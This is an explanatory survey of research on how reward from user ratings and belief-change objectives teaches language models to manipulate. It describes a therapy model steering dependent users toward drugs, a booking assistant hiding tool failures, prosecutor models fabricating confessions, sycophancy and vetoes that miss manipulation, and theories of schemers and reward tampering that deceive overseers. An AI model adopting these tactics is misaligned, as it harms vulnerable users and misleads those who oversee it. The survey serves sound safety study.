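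The model could tell exploitable users from others because each conversation began with notes about the user, imitating the memory feature of a chat service. The notes described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. In one test, the researchers gave the trained model two versions of an angry restaurant owner that differed only in these traits. It praised the independent version for admitting the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the dependent version that his staff and family were to blame and that he should yell at them more.

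The ratings show why training favoured this selective behaviour. Training a model only on exploitable users raised the average rating they gave it from 4.3 to 8.6, but lowered the average from other users from 6.8 to 1.4. If a model couldn't tell the two groups apart, treating everyone as exploitable would raise its overall average only if more than about 55% of users were exploitable. If only 2% were, it would lower the average from about 6.7 to 1.6. A model that could tell them apart could keep the good ratings from the majority and also get higher ratings from the minority.

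Those extra gains barely change the overall average, since raising the ratings of 2% of users from 4.3 to 8.6 adds less than 0.1 to it. The model trained on the mixed population was rated 6.5 by exploitable users and 7.1 by the rest, so roughly nine-tenths of the improvement in its average came from people it treated well. A developer who watched only the average would have seen a modest improvement and no sign of the harm. The model could still learn to treat the two groups differently because the notes distinguished them, so what it learned about one group didn't have to change how it treated the other.

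The researchers also tried less obvious cues than the word "gullible" in populations where half the users were exploitable. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the rest, the model learned even faster. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful. The model found it harder to use subtle differences in a single opening message. When both groups sent identical opening messages and the model had to learn from the user's reply, 75% of its conversations with exploitable users were harmful, compared with 20% with other users. In this version, the judge that measured harm could have detected at most about 90%.

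Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained with 10% exploitable users to write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one trace, it recommended methamphetamine to help a man keep his job and added that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back. Training had never rewarded written reasoning, yet the model's reasoning had shifted to support the answers that training rewarded. These traces may not reflect how the model chose its answers, so they are weak evidence of a plan to manipulate. Its different treatment of otherwise identical users is better evidence, because it shows that the model systematically adapted its answers to what each user would reward.

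### Why filters and standard tests failed

An outside reader can easily see that a therapist shouldn't recommend heroin, so Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before they could be used for training. They tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used vetoed conversations as negative examples. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version worked well everywhere.

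In booking assistance, the vetoes stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. This advice looked reasonable and pleased the user without mentioning the error. The vetoing model could see the error, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, but it missed many of these cases. In a talk called *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after a filter removes one form of manipulation, so another can appear.

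In therapy talk and political questions, the vetoes failed in a different way. They removed most of the harmful conversations, leaving mostly borderline ones that the vetoing model had classified as harmless, but the trained model still learned to give harmful answers consistently. It apparently learned from the borderline conversations that more encouragement or agreement was better, and went further in that direction than any example it was trained on. Keeping manipulation out of the rewarded examples is therefore not enough to prevent it if steps toward it are still rewarded.

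Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to help, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. The safety examples taught good behaviour in other conversations but did not stop users from rewarding bad behaviour in their own. Lowering the reward for harmful answers would change the incentive more directly.

The researchers then ran standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the truth. Higher scores are worse.

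| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

After training, the booking model lied to its users, but its scores on sycophancy tests were exactly the same as before. The tests measure whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user disagrees, or praises a poem more when the user likes it. They don't include a failed booking or a note that the user depends on the chatbot, so they don't trigger the behaviour that training rewarded. Adding safety data made the therapy model look better than the original without making it much safer for exploitable users. A language model that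 reads conversations from the training settings can catch the more obvious harm, but usually only the developer has access to those settings.

### Were the users too easy to exploit?

Williams and colleagues made their users exploitable. They also made the booking tool fail every time and made harmful actions turn out well for the user, choices they acknowledge are unrealistic. Their experiments guaranteed that an incentive to manipulate was present and tested whether training would reveal it and lead the model to pursue it. The experiments can't show how often real users reward manipulation.

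These choices also made the behaviour easier to find. If the booking tool failed 1% of the time, a model that lied about one failure in 1,000 would tell its first lie after about 100,000 conversations on average, compared with about 1,000 if the tool always failed. A commercial service could have that many conversations in a day, so the lower failure rate would delay the problem more than prevent it. But real users don't rate every answer, and some would come back to complain after finding that the restaurant had no record of their booking.

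The objection affects some settings more than others. The results for action advice depend heavily on the assumption that harmful choices bring good experiences. The results for therapy talk require some users who reward encouragement and a way for the model to recognise them, though the experiment with 2% shows that these users can be few. The results for booking assistance require much less, because the incentive comes from errors that users can't see, and even a sensible user may well prefer to hear that the booking succeeded.

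### Human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested their models on real people, though only after training. They trained the models with RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing programs. A reward model scored the answers, while programs earned reward by passing the two easiest tests. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct.

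After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved their wrong answers rose by 24% for the stories and 18% for the programs, as Gizmodo reported. On the stories, models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The researchers had not asked for this and presented it as an unintended result of a standard method.

An appendix to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes models that were rewarded only for correct output. The models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the stories, the models had no incentive to explain their answers well, and their unconvincing explanations left people unsure. Giving correct answers and giving convincing ones therefore took partly different skills, and rewarding one did not reliably improve the other.

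In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up had caused much of the effect. Carroll had also co-led the study of simulated users, and the critics had planned to build on the work of Wen and colleagues. When they reran the story experiment, their trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

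The explanation was in the code, which cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88% of examples the model didn't have enough information to find the right answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model that could read it, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

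The critics attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have made some difference. Each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and the critics didn't run the tests that would have separated these causes. They also didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. They found that the code cut off around a third of the programming problems and limited answers to a length that may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

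Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because people who check an AI's work often lack the time to read a long source, and smaller companies may also have to shorten what their models read. They added that they had neither told the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. Their reply is a fair defence of limiting what the reward model reads, since a hurried rater would have similarly limited information. It is a weaker one for withholding the story from the model that answers, because that model then can't improve by learning to answer correctly. The original paper mentioned neither restriction.

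The dispute narrows the finding. Training made a model's wrong answers more persuasive when the model couldn't work out the truth and its grader couldn't check it. When both could read the story, training made the model more accurate, even though persuasive writing could still have earned reward. Whether RLHF teaches a model to mislead therefore depends partly on whether honest work is an easier way to raise the score. Raters employed by a developer are also harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge it and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

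### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

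OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

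OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data to measure that data's effect. It was also unsure about the role of memory, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases but, as far as it could tell, not in general. The episode is good evidence that a reward based on real users' feedback can contribute to harmful flattery in a widely used product. It does not show that the model had learned to identify vulnerable users or lie about its work, as the models in the simulations had.

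OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on release specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. A trial that relies on users' approval can't easily catch sycophancy, because a model that has learned to win approval by flattery should do well in it.

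OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which in effect means optimizing over a longer horizon.

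## What do models learn when changing a belief is the reward?

Training on users' ratings rewards influence over beliefs only indirectly, because people also rate answers on other grounds. Some newer experiments reward a model only for changing a listener's belief. These experiments certainly create an incentive to influence beliefs, so they can show whether training teaches models to manipulate or to make better honest arguments.

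### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as prosecutors, using records of 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabrication easy to identify. If the prosecutor cites a confession that isn't on the list, the prosecutor made it up.

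The prosecutors were small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model played the juror and could not see the evidence list. The prosecutor spoke three times. After each speech, the juror gave a probability of guilt and its reasons, and the prosecutor saw both before speaking again. A neutral juror started at 0.5, while a stubborn one started at 0.1 and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

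The reward for a trial was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, $\mu_3$ is the probability after the third speech, and $r_f$ is a small bonus for answering in the right format. Nothing in the reward depended on the truth. The prompt did tell the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. The juror's prompt warned that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but added that whatever it revealed was always true.

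Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors for 100 steps with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, and tested them on 100 trials not used in training. Against the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so the trained prosecutors made this sceptical juror almost certain of guilt in nearly every case, whether the evidence was strong or weak.

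Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The 4-billion-parameter model fabricated something in nearly every trial when trained against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials when trained against the neutral one. The models also distorted real evidence more often and told the juror what to believe, for example by announcing that the probability of guilt was now over 90%.

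In one case, a constable found a sailor's missing clothes under a bed in the room of a man named Gutteridge. After the prosecutor's first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and noted that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In the second speech, the prosecutor produced a confession in Gutteridge's handwriting and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was on the evidence list, and video did not exist when the Old Bailey heard the case. In a forgery trial, the 8-billion-parameter model invented a forensic examiner, bank records and a recorded confession when the juror was already 92% sure.

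The fabrications answered the doubts the juror had just expressed. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes another training method, which rewards a persuader during the conversation by probing a simulated listener's inner beliefs. Models trained this way learned to work out the listener's position before acting on it, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

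### Why did training favour fabrication?

Honest argument also moved the juror. Wei and colleagues classified the prosecutors' tactics into 42 types, 31 of which they considered aligned and 11 misaligned. They then collected 8,800 trials in which the models had received different instructions, including instructions to use only one named tactic. For each tactic $k$, they calculated

$$r_k = \mathrm{Corr}\left(\tilde{x}_{i,k},\, \tilde{y}_i\right)$$

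where $x_{i,k}$ is 1 if the prosecutor used the tactic in trial $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is the juror's final belief. The tildes mean that the researchers first subtracted the typical values for that case and for that combination of model and instructions. Without this step, a tactic could look persuasive merely because prosecutors used it in easy cases.

Misrepresentation, false information and dictating the juror's belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final belief, but several aligned tactics, including logical appeal, were also associated with it. These are correlations, and a single speech often mixes tactics, so they don't show how much each tactic would achieve alone. The list of aligned tactics is also generous, since it includes anchoring, time pressure and playing on confirmation bias, which pressure or exploit people more than they inform them.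 Logical appeal is the clearest example of an honest tactic that was associated with more reward.

The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so Wei and colleagues conclude that training could favour whichever effective tactics were easiest to find and exploit. Fabrication was easy to find because the models already made up about one claim per trial before training. By contrast, EleutherAI had trouble teaching Qwen3 models of similar size to exploit faulty coding tests, which those models rarely did without being asked. The prosecutors' speeches probably already contained so much logical argument that training could add little more.

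Strong genuine evidence soon runs out, but a prosecutor who fabricates can always invent more, such as a confession as damning as the case requires. Fabrication also carried no risk, because the juror could not check anything and had been told to believe everything. Honest speeches could raise the score, but in a weak case the highest score probably required fabrication.

Wei and colleagues later trained a prosecutor with a penalty for misaligned tactics. It argued the case of the sailor's clothes honestly, from the listed evidence, and brought the same stubborn juror's belief to 0.35 after one speech and 0.82 after two.

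### Did the models know they were making things up?

The handwritten confession looks like a lie, but it may have been an error if the model couldn't tell that the note wasn't in evidence. To test this, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models from those stages whether the claims were true. In one version, the model saw the case and the evidence list and judged the claim without playing a role. In the other, the researchers replayed the trial until just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

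The models accepted some of their own fabrications as true. When judging the same claims, models from later in training made more mistakes than earlier ones. But the claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false, perhaps because they were more extravagant. Models also made more mistakes in the prosecutor's role than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was deception and some was *hallucination*, in which a model produces a falsehood without recognising it as one.

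The test in the role is hard to interpret. If a model playing the prosecutor vouches for an invented note under questioning, it may believe the note is real, or it may be keeping up the lie. The test outside the role avoids this problem, but it measures whether the model can recognise a falsehood when asked, which it may not have done while writing its speech.

In their written reasoning, the models sometimes seem more careless than calculating. In an assault trial, the 4-billion-parameter model had a list of forbidden tactics and wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims. It then presented an invented letter from the victim's secretary. In its speech, it dated the letter two days before the assault but called this a week. It also treated the letter as a threat by the defendant, though the words it quoted were a warning to him.

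Wei and colleagues tested whether models fabricated only because they couldn't recognise fabrications. They trained models to detect fabrications while also training them to persuade. The examples included real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and claims the models had invented, so that the models couldn't rely on length or style to tell them apart. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but used about as many misaligned tactics per trial as before. This measure counts each tactic once per trial, so it would miss a fall from six fabricated claims to three. Even so, the models can't have used such tactics mainly because they failed to recognise falsehoods.

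If a deceiver must know that the belief it causes is false, only some of these fabrications count as deception. But reward made them more common because they misled the juror, and it would do the same for misleading claims that the model believed. A developer who looked only for conscious lies would miss those claims.

### Instructions, demonstrations and penalties

Wei and colleagues first told the models which tactics were allowed and which were forbidden. Before any training, this reduced the average number of misaligned tactics per trial by 6.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. They also fine-tuned models on 614 *clean demonstrations*, transcripts in which the prosecutor used no misaligned tactics. With demonstrations from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%. But once the models began training on belief shift alone,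 they quickly returned to the forbidden tactics, though those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the rest.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from it for each misaligned tactic that a judge model found in a trial, and trained the prosecutors for 200 steps.

| Training | Misaligned tactics, 4B | Misaligned tactics, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
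|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift only, plain prompt | up more than 25% | up more than 25% | up about 76% | up about 132% |
| Guidance and penalty | down 56.7% | down 55.3% | up 27.3% | up 26.0% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and penalty | down 72.1% | down 60.5% | up 31.0% | up 48.5% |

The penalised models gained much less persuasive power. Some of that reduction is desirable, because a juror should not become certain of guilt because of an invented confession. But Wei and colleagues also think that the models trained without GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations did not explore enough to find effective honest tactics. With those demonstrations, the small models balanced persuasion against misaligned tactics about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did.

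Penalties reduced coercive tactics, such as dictating the juror's verdict, more than they reduced distortion and false information. This may be partly because the 0.3 penalty for false information applies only once per trial, so a prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent five more without further penalty. A fabricated confession could also easily raise the belief of a juror who starts at 0.1 by more than the 0.3 penalty.

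The figures also depend heavily on one model. The Qwen model that played the juror also counted the misaligned tactics and imposed the penalties, so a prosecutor might have learned to word its distortions in ways that this model overlooked. Doctoral students in computer science reviewed the model's judgements on 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was high at 0.81. The sample included transcripts from penalised models but none from the models trained on belief shift alone, which fabricated the most. The balance between persuasion and misaligned tactics looked similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror.

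### Penalising false beliefs directly

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had earlier tried a penalty based on what the listener ends up believing, which doesn't require a list of forbidden tactics. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\right)$$

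Here $\phi$ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and $n$ is the number of messages from the speaker. Each term adds up how far the beliefs are from the facts. Suppose a house has no garage, and a seller's single message raises a buyer's confidence that it has one from 0.5 to 0.9. The buyer's belief is now 0.4 further from the truth, so the score is 0.4. The measure counts any message that leaves the listener more wrong, including a misleading true statement or an honest mistake. Its correlation with human ratings of deceptiveness was 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures.

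The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house. They report belief misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Meta's own instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained on task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained with the penalty, best result | 0.40 | 0.11 |

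Compared with Meta's instruction-tuned version, the model trained with the penalty showed about three-quarters less belief misalignment and earned about a quarter less task reward. The penalty may not have caused the drop in reward, since the model trained only on task reward lost just as much, although it was trained with a different algorithm. The experiment is also weak evidence on whether rewarding success makes a model more deceptive. Training on task reward left deception almost unchanged, but it also failed to make the model better at the task, whereas the prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' study did improve at theirs.

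Penalising false beliefs works only when developers know the truth. The researchers knew the truth about the house because they had set its five features themselves. A developer training an assistant to give financial advice would not have a list of the relevant facts for every conversation.

### When the reward requires a false belief

*Towards Safe and Self-Evolving Conversational Agents* (Hakkani-Tür, 2026) describes an experiment by Hakkani-Tür, Nimet Beyza Bozdag and others whose reward, unlike the Old Bailey one, could not be earned even partly by honest means. A target model first answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and a persuader then had one message to make it switch to a particular wrong answer. Reinforcement learning raised the persuader's success rate from 24% to 94%. The trained persuaders relied mainly on fabricated citations, false authority and confident misstatement.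 They had trained against a single small Qwen model, but their success rate also rose by 72 percentage points against a Llama model and by 24 points against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

Training directly against GPT-4o-mini failed because the untrained persuader succeeded in only about 0.5% of attempts, too few for it to learn from the reward. A persuader already trained against the easier target succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 25% of the time, and further training raised this to 38%. The incentive to deceive GPT-4o-mini was the same in both runs, but training raised the success rate only after the persuader had learned the necessary habits against the easier target.

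Commercial and political persuasion falls between these two tasks, since a seller or candidate can often win honestly but may win more often by lying. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful, much as the prosecutors fabricated evidence after being told to be honest.

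### Would real people have rewarded the same tactics?

All of these listeners were language models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models' judgments of what would change a person's mind and what had actually changed people's minds. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. If the Old Bailey juror had the same bias, it would have been especially easy to sway with invented documents and expert witnesses. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their juror may not respond as people do.

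The prosecutors' size is another limit. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model behaved much like the smaller ones, but it is still small compared with the models companies deploy. A more capable prosecutor might build a better honest case or invent more plausible evidence, and these experiments can't show which it would learn first.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with language models. In one condition, a reward model trained on earlier conversations predicted how much each possible reply would change the person's mind, and the system sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Both changes are small, but the method put little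 pressure on the models to persuade, because it only chose among replies they already tended to write.

Inaccuracy did not seem to make the model more persuasive. Conversations were about 0.3 points more persuasive for each extra factual claim the model made. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points but it became no more persuasive, so they suspect that the falsehoods were a by-product of packing in more information. However, this was a mild test compared with the prosecutors that went from one invented claim to six. One more false statistic may also matter little in the general policy arguments that participants heard, while an invented confession could matter far more to a juror who has no way to check it.

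## Could a model manipulate in ways that training never rewarded?

The simulated therapists and prosecutors learned to manipulate in ways that training had rewarded. The exploration objection applies only to behaviour learned this way, because a system must try a behaviour before reward can strengthen it. But training in some situations also affects how a system behaves in others. An assistant that was never rewarded for lying might still lie after release, either because training gave it a goal that lying would serve or because it had learned to cheat on other tasks.

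### Different motives, same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a method for predicting which motives training is likely to produce. It describes a system as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that affect what the system does in certain situations, such as the trash-collecting robot's routine for grabbing trash. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Some patterns are *motivations*, which favour whatever action the system expects to bring about a particular result. Calling a pattern a motivation only summarises how the system behaves, and doesn't imply that the network contains anything like a human desire.

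The method uses a causal graph. In one example, an AI trains on coding tasks and earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from a reward model. Arrows run from the AI's actions to the tests and the score, from those to the reward, and from the reward to the pattern's influence over the released system. More arrows run from that influence to whatever the system can bring about, such as a large number of paperclips in the distant future. To judge how strongly training favours a motive, one finds the motive's target on the graph and checks whether pursuing it would increase the pattern's influence.

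The answer can depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose it wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If its best option is to pass the tests, training strengthens this motive, because passing raises both the logged number and the real reward. If it can edit the log file, it does that instead, and training doesn't strengthen the motive because the real reward stays the same.

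Three kinds of motive do as well as possible in this graph. They can produce identical behaviour in training, but they lead to different behaviour in new situations. Suppose an assistant is trained only on spreadsheets that its users always check, so honest reports always earn the most reward. After release, it summarises long contracts for people who can't check its work.

*Fitness-seekers* want influence over the released system or something that leads almost directly to it. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which wants the reward itself. A reward-seeking assistant would be honest about spreadsheets but lie about a contract once it worked out that the lie would score better, even if it had never told such a lie. It's less clear what it would do if nobody was scoring the summary. Mallen and Shlegeris think it would probably act on the chance that it was still in training.

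*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes other members of this family. One seeks only the credit that training gives to its current action. When a single reward arrives at the end of a task, this system behaves exactly like an ordinary reward-seeker. Under a method such as MONA, which credits each step separately, it would have no reason to build a user's trust now in order to exploit it later. Another kind, the influence-seeker, aims to remain in use and will give up reward to do so. Developers could look for reward-seekers with an *honest test*, in which they credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker that believed them would accept, even knowing they would then try to train the tendency away. An influence-seeker would refuse in order to stay in use. It would also avoid lying to users if discovery might get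 it withdrawn, but it would have a lasting reason to mislead its developers about its aims.

*Schemers* behave well in training to gain influence that would later help them get something they want, such as the paperclips. A schemer doesn't care about a contract summary for its own sake. It would probably be honest with users while honesty kept it in use, but deceive people, especially its overseers, when this could bring it lasting power. It might also misjudge an opportunity and fall into a trap set by developers. A schemer's goal may also vary by context. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus schemed for animal welfare in some contexts and for harmlessness in others, though it rarely schemed.

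The third kind is a mixture of narrower drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a *kludge*. A coding AI might have one drive to pass tests and another to write in the style that the reward model prefers. An assistant like this would mislead people about contracts only if one of its drives happened to produce that behavior. If it had learned to report what it found, it would probably report what it found in contracts too. But an assistant that had learned to sound certain because raters liked certainty would sound certain even about clauses it had misread, without considering what the user believed.

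The argument from untried behaviour is strongest for these mixtures. Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to doubt that drives will stay so narrow. When an AI has no suitable habit for a training task but can work out what would score well, reward strengthens the general motive that led it to work this out. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, the AI may need only one habit for each.

### What the causal graph leaves open

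All three kinds fit the reward equally well, so other considerations must decide between them. Mallen and Shlegeris call these *implicit priors*. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than many separate habits. Schemers might also be more likely because there are many possible long-term goals and nearly all of them lead to scheming. But habits are quicker to compute. And if a schemer only ever needs to pursue reward in training, it may lose the unused reasoning about why it does so and become a reward-seeker.

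Pretraining matters too. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without engaging in some kinds of reward hacking that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. They don't expect training to have fully optimised the behaviour of dangerously capable systems either. They also accept that if training penalises a crude cheat a few times early on, the AI may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. The exploration objection therefore still stands under their model, but it has to apply to motives as well as to individual lies.

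Developers also test models before release and retrain those that misbehave. This selects against obvious reward-seekers and, ideally, for models with the motives their developers intended. But if the tests can't identify influence-seekers and schemers, this process can favour those models instead, because they are trying to pass the tests.

Mallen has since said that the original account should have emphasized its omissions more. In a comment on the essay, Oliver Habryka had pointed to reflection, in which an AI thinks about its own aims and revises them. Mallen now thinks reflection might be the main source of an AI's motives. AIs that share memories or messages might also pass motives on to one another after release, much as people do through culture. Mallen still considers the model useful in the short to medium term, because the same reward hacking could come from a habit that stays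 within familiar tasks or from a motive that leads the system to find new strategies as it becomes more capable.

Other readers questioned the priors. One argued that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. Much the same objection applies to Krakovna and Kramar's random draw. Another reader thought the first dangerous systems would be far from optimal, so the priors deserved more study than the graph. This reader saw more promise in shaping motives directly, by training a model on written descriptions of its own character, and doubted that this approach fitted the framework. Mallen replied that the graph can include any process that selects behaviour, not just reward.

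Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motivation is so flexible that it can describe any behaviour, since one can always invent a separate motive for each situation. The graph can rule out motives that would lose reward in training, but to predict whether an assistant will lie about contracts, one also has to know which of the remaining motives it acquired.

### When would reward-seeking win?

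The toy model in *Physics of RL* deals with part of that question. In each training environment, an AI either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a habit specific to that environment. Its expected reward is

$$R = p\,s_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{habit}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that it reasons about reward, $s_{\text{seek}}$ is how well it does when it reasons this way, and $s_{\text{habit}}$ is how well it does otherwise. Training changes all three. It makes reward-seeking more common when $s_{\text{seek}}$ is larger than $s_{\text{habit}}$, and it improves each skill in proportion to how often the AI uses it. Either skill could eventually become perfect, so an AI can master every task without ever thinking about reward.

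Suppose the AI initially seeks reward in one attempt in 1,000 and succeeds in 80% of those attempts, while its habit initially succeeds 50% of the time. Let a sigmoid parameter set each quantity, as in the earlier example of the rare lie, with a learning rate of 1. Because the AI uses the habit nearly all the time, the habit improves quickly and reaches 80% after about 6.5 steps. By then, reward-seeking has become less than a tenth of a percent more common and has no advantage left.

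If training covers many environments at once, learning to reason about reward in one makes reward-seeking equally more common in all the others, while a habit learned in one environment helps only there. With about 1,200 environments, reward-seeking takes over before the habits catch up. If it had started out in one attempt in 10,000, this would take about 12,000 environments. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking also needs more environments to take over when it is rarer at the start, and the relation is close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic.

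The result depends on reward-seeking carrying over between environments more easily than habits do. If habits carried over just as easily, they would improve faster by the same factor, and no number of environments would be enough in this example. The model also assumes that every attempt is clearly of one type or the other, and that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help the AI when it reasons about reward. The second assumption is unrealistic, and relaxing it would make reward-seeking easier to learn. One reader objected that the model ignores the downsides of learning both. If reward-seeking depends on the same skills as the habit, an AI may gain little by doing so.

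*Physics of RL* proposes measuring these quantities by fine-tuning language models until reward-seeking is common enough to study, training them in single environments, and checking how far the reasoning and the skills carry over to others. Until somebody does this, the model shows only that a varied training programme could make initially rare reward-seeking common, not that any existing programme has. Even a reward-seeker may act much as its developers intended if it reasons about what a good grader would reward.

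### Does learned cheating spread to other tasks?

Experiments have studied how reward hacking spreads more closely than they have studied how motives form. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an Anthropic experiment, Denison and colleagues led Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Practice in milder kinds of gaming could lead to this tampering, though very rarely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes that the experiment's conditions were constructed.

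In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much stronger effect in coding environments that the company used to train its real models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) explains that MacDiarmid's team first told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents, and then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for instance by pretending to share their developers' aims, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging work. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

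Exploration still mattered, since Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover the cheats without the documents or instructions. Once Claude had found them, though, the effects went well beyond what training had rewarded. Anthropic found three remedies: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which changes the training instructions so that cheating no longer violates them.

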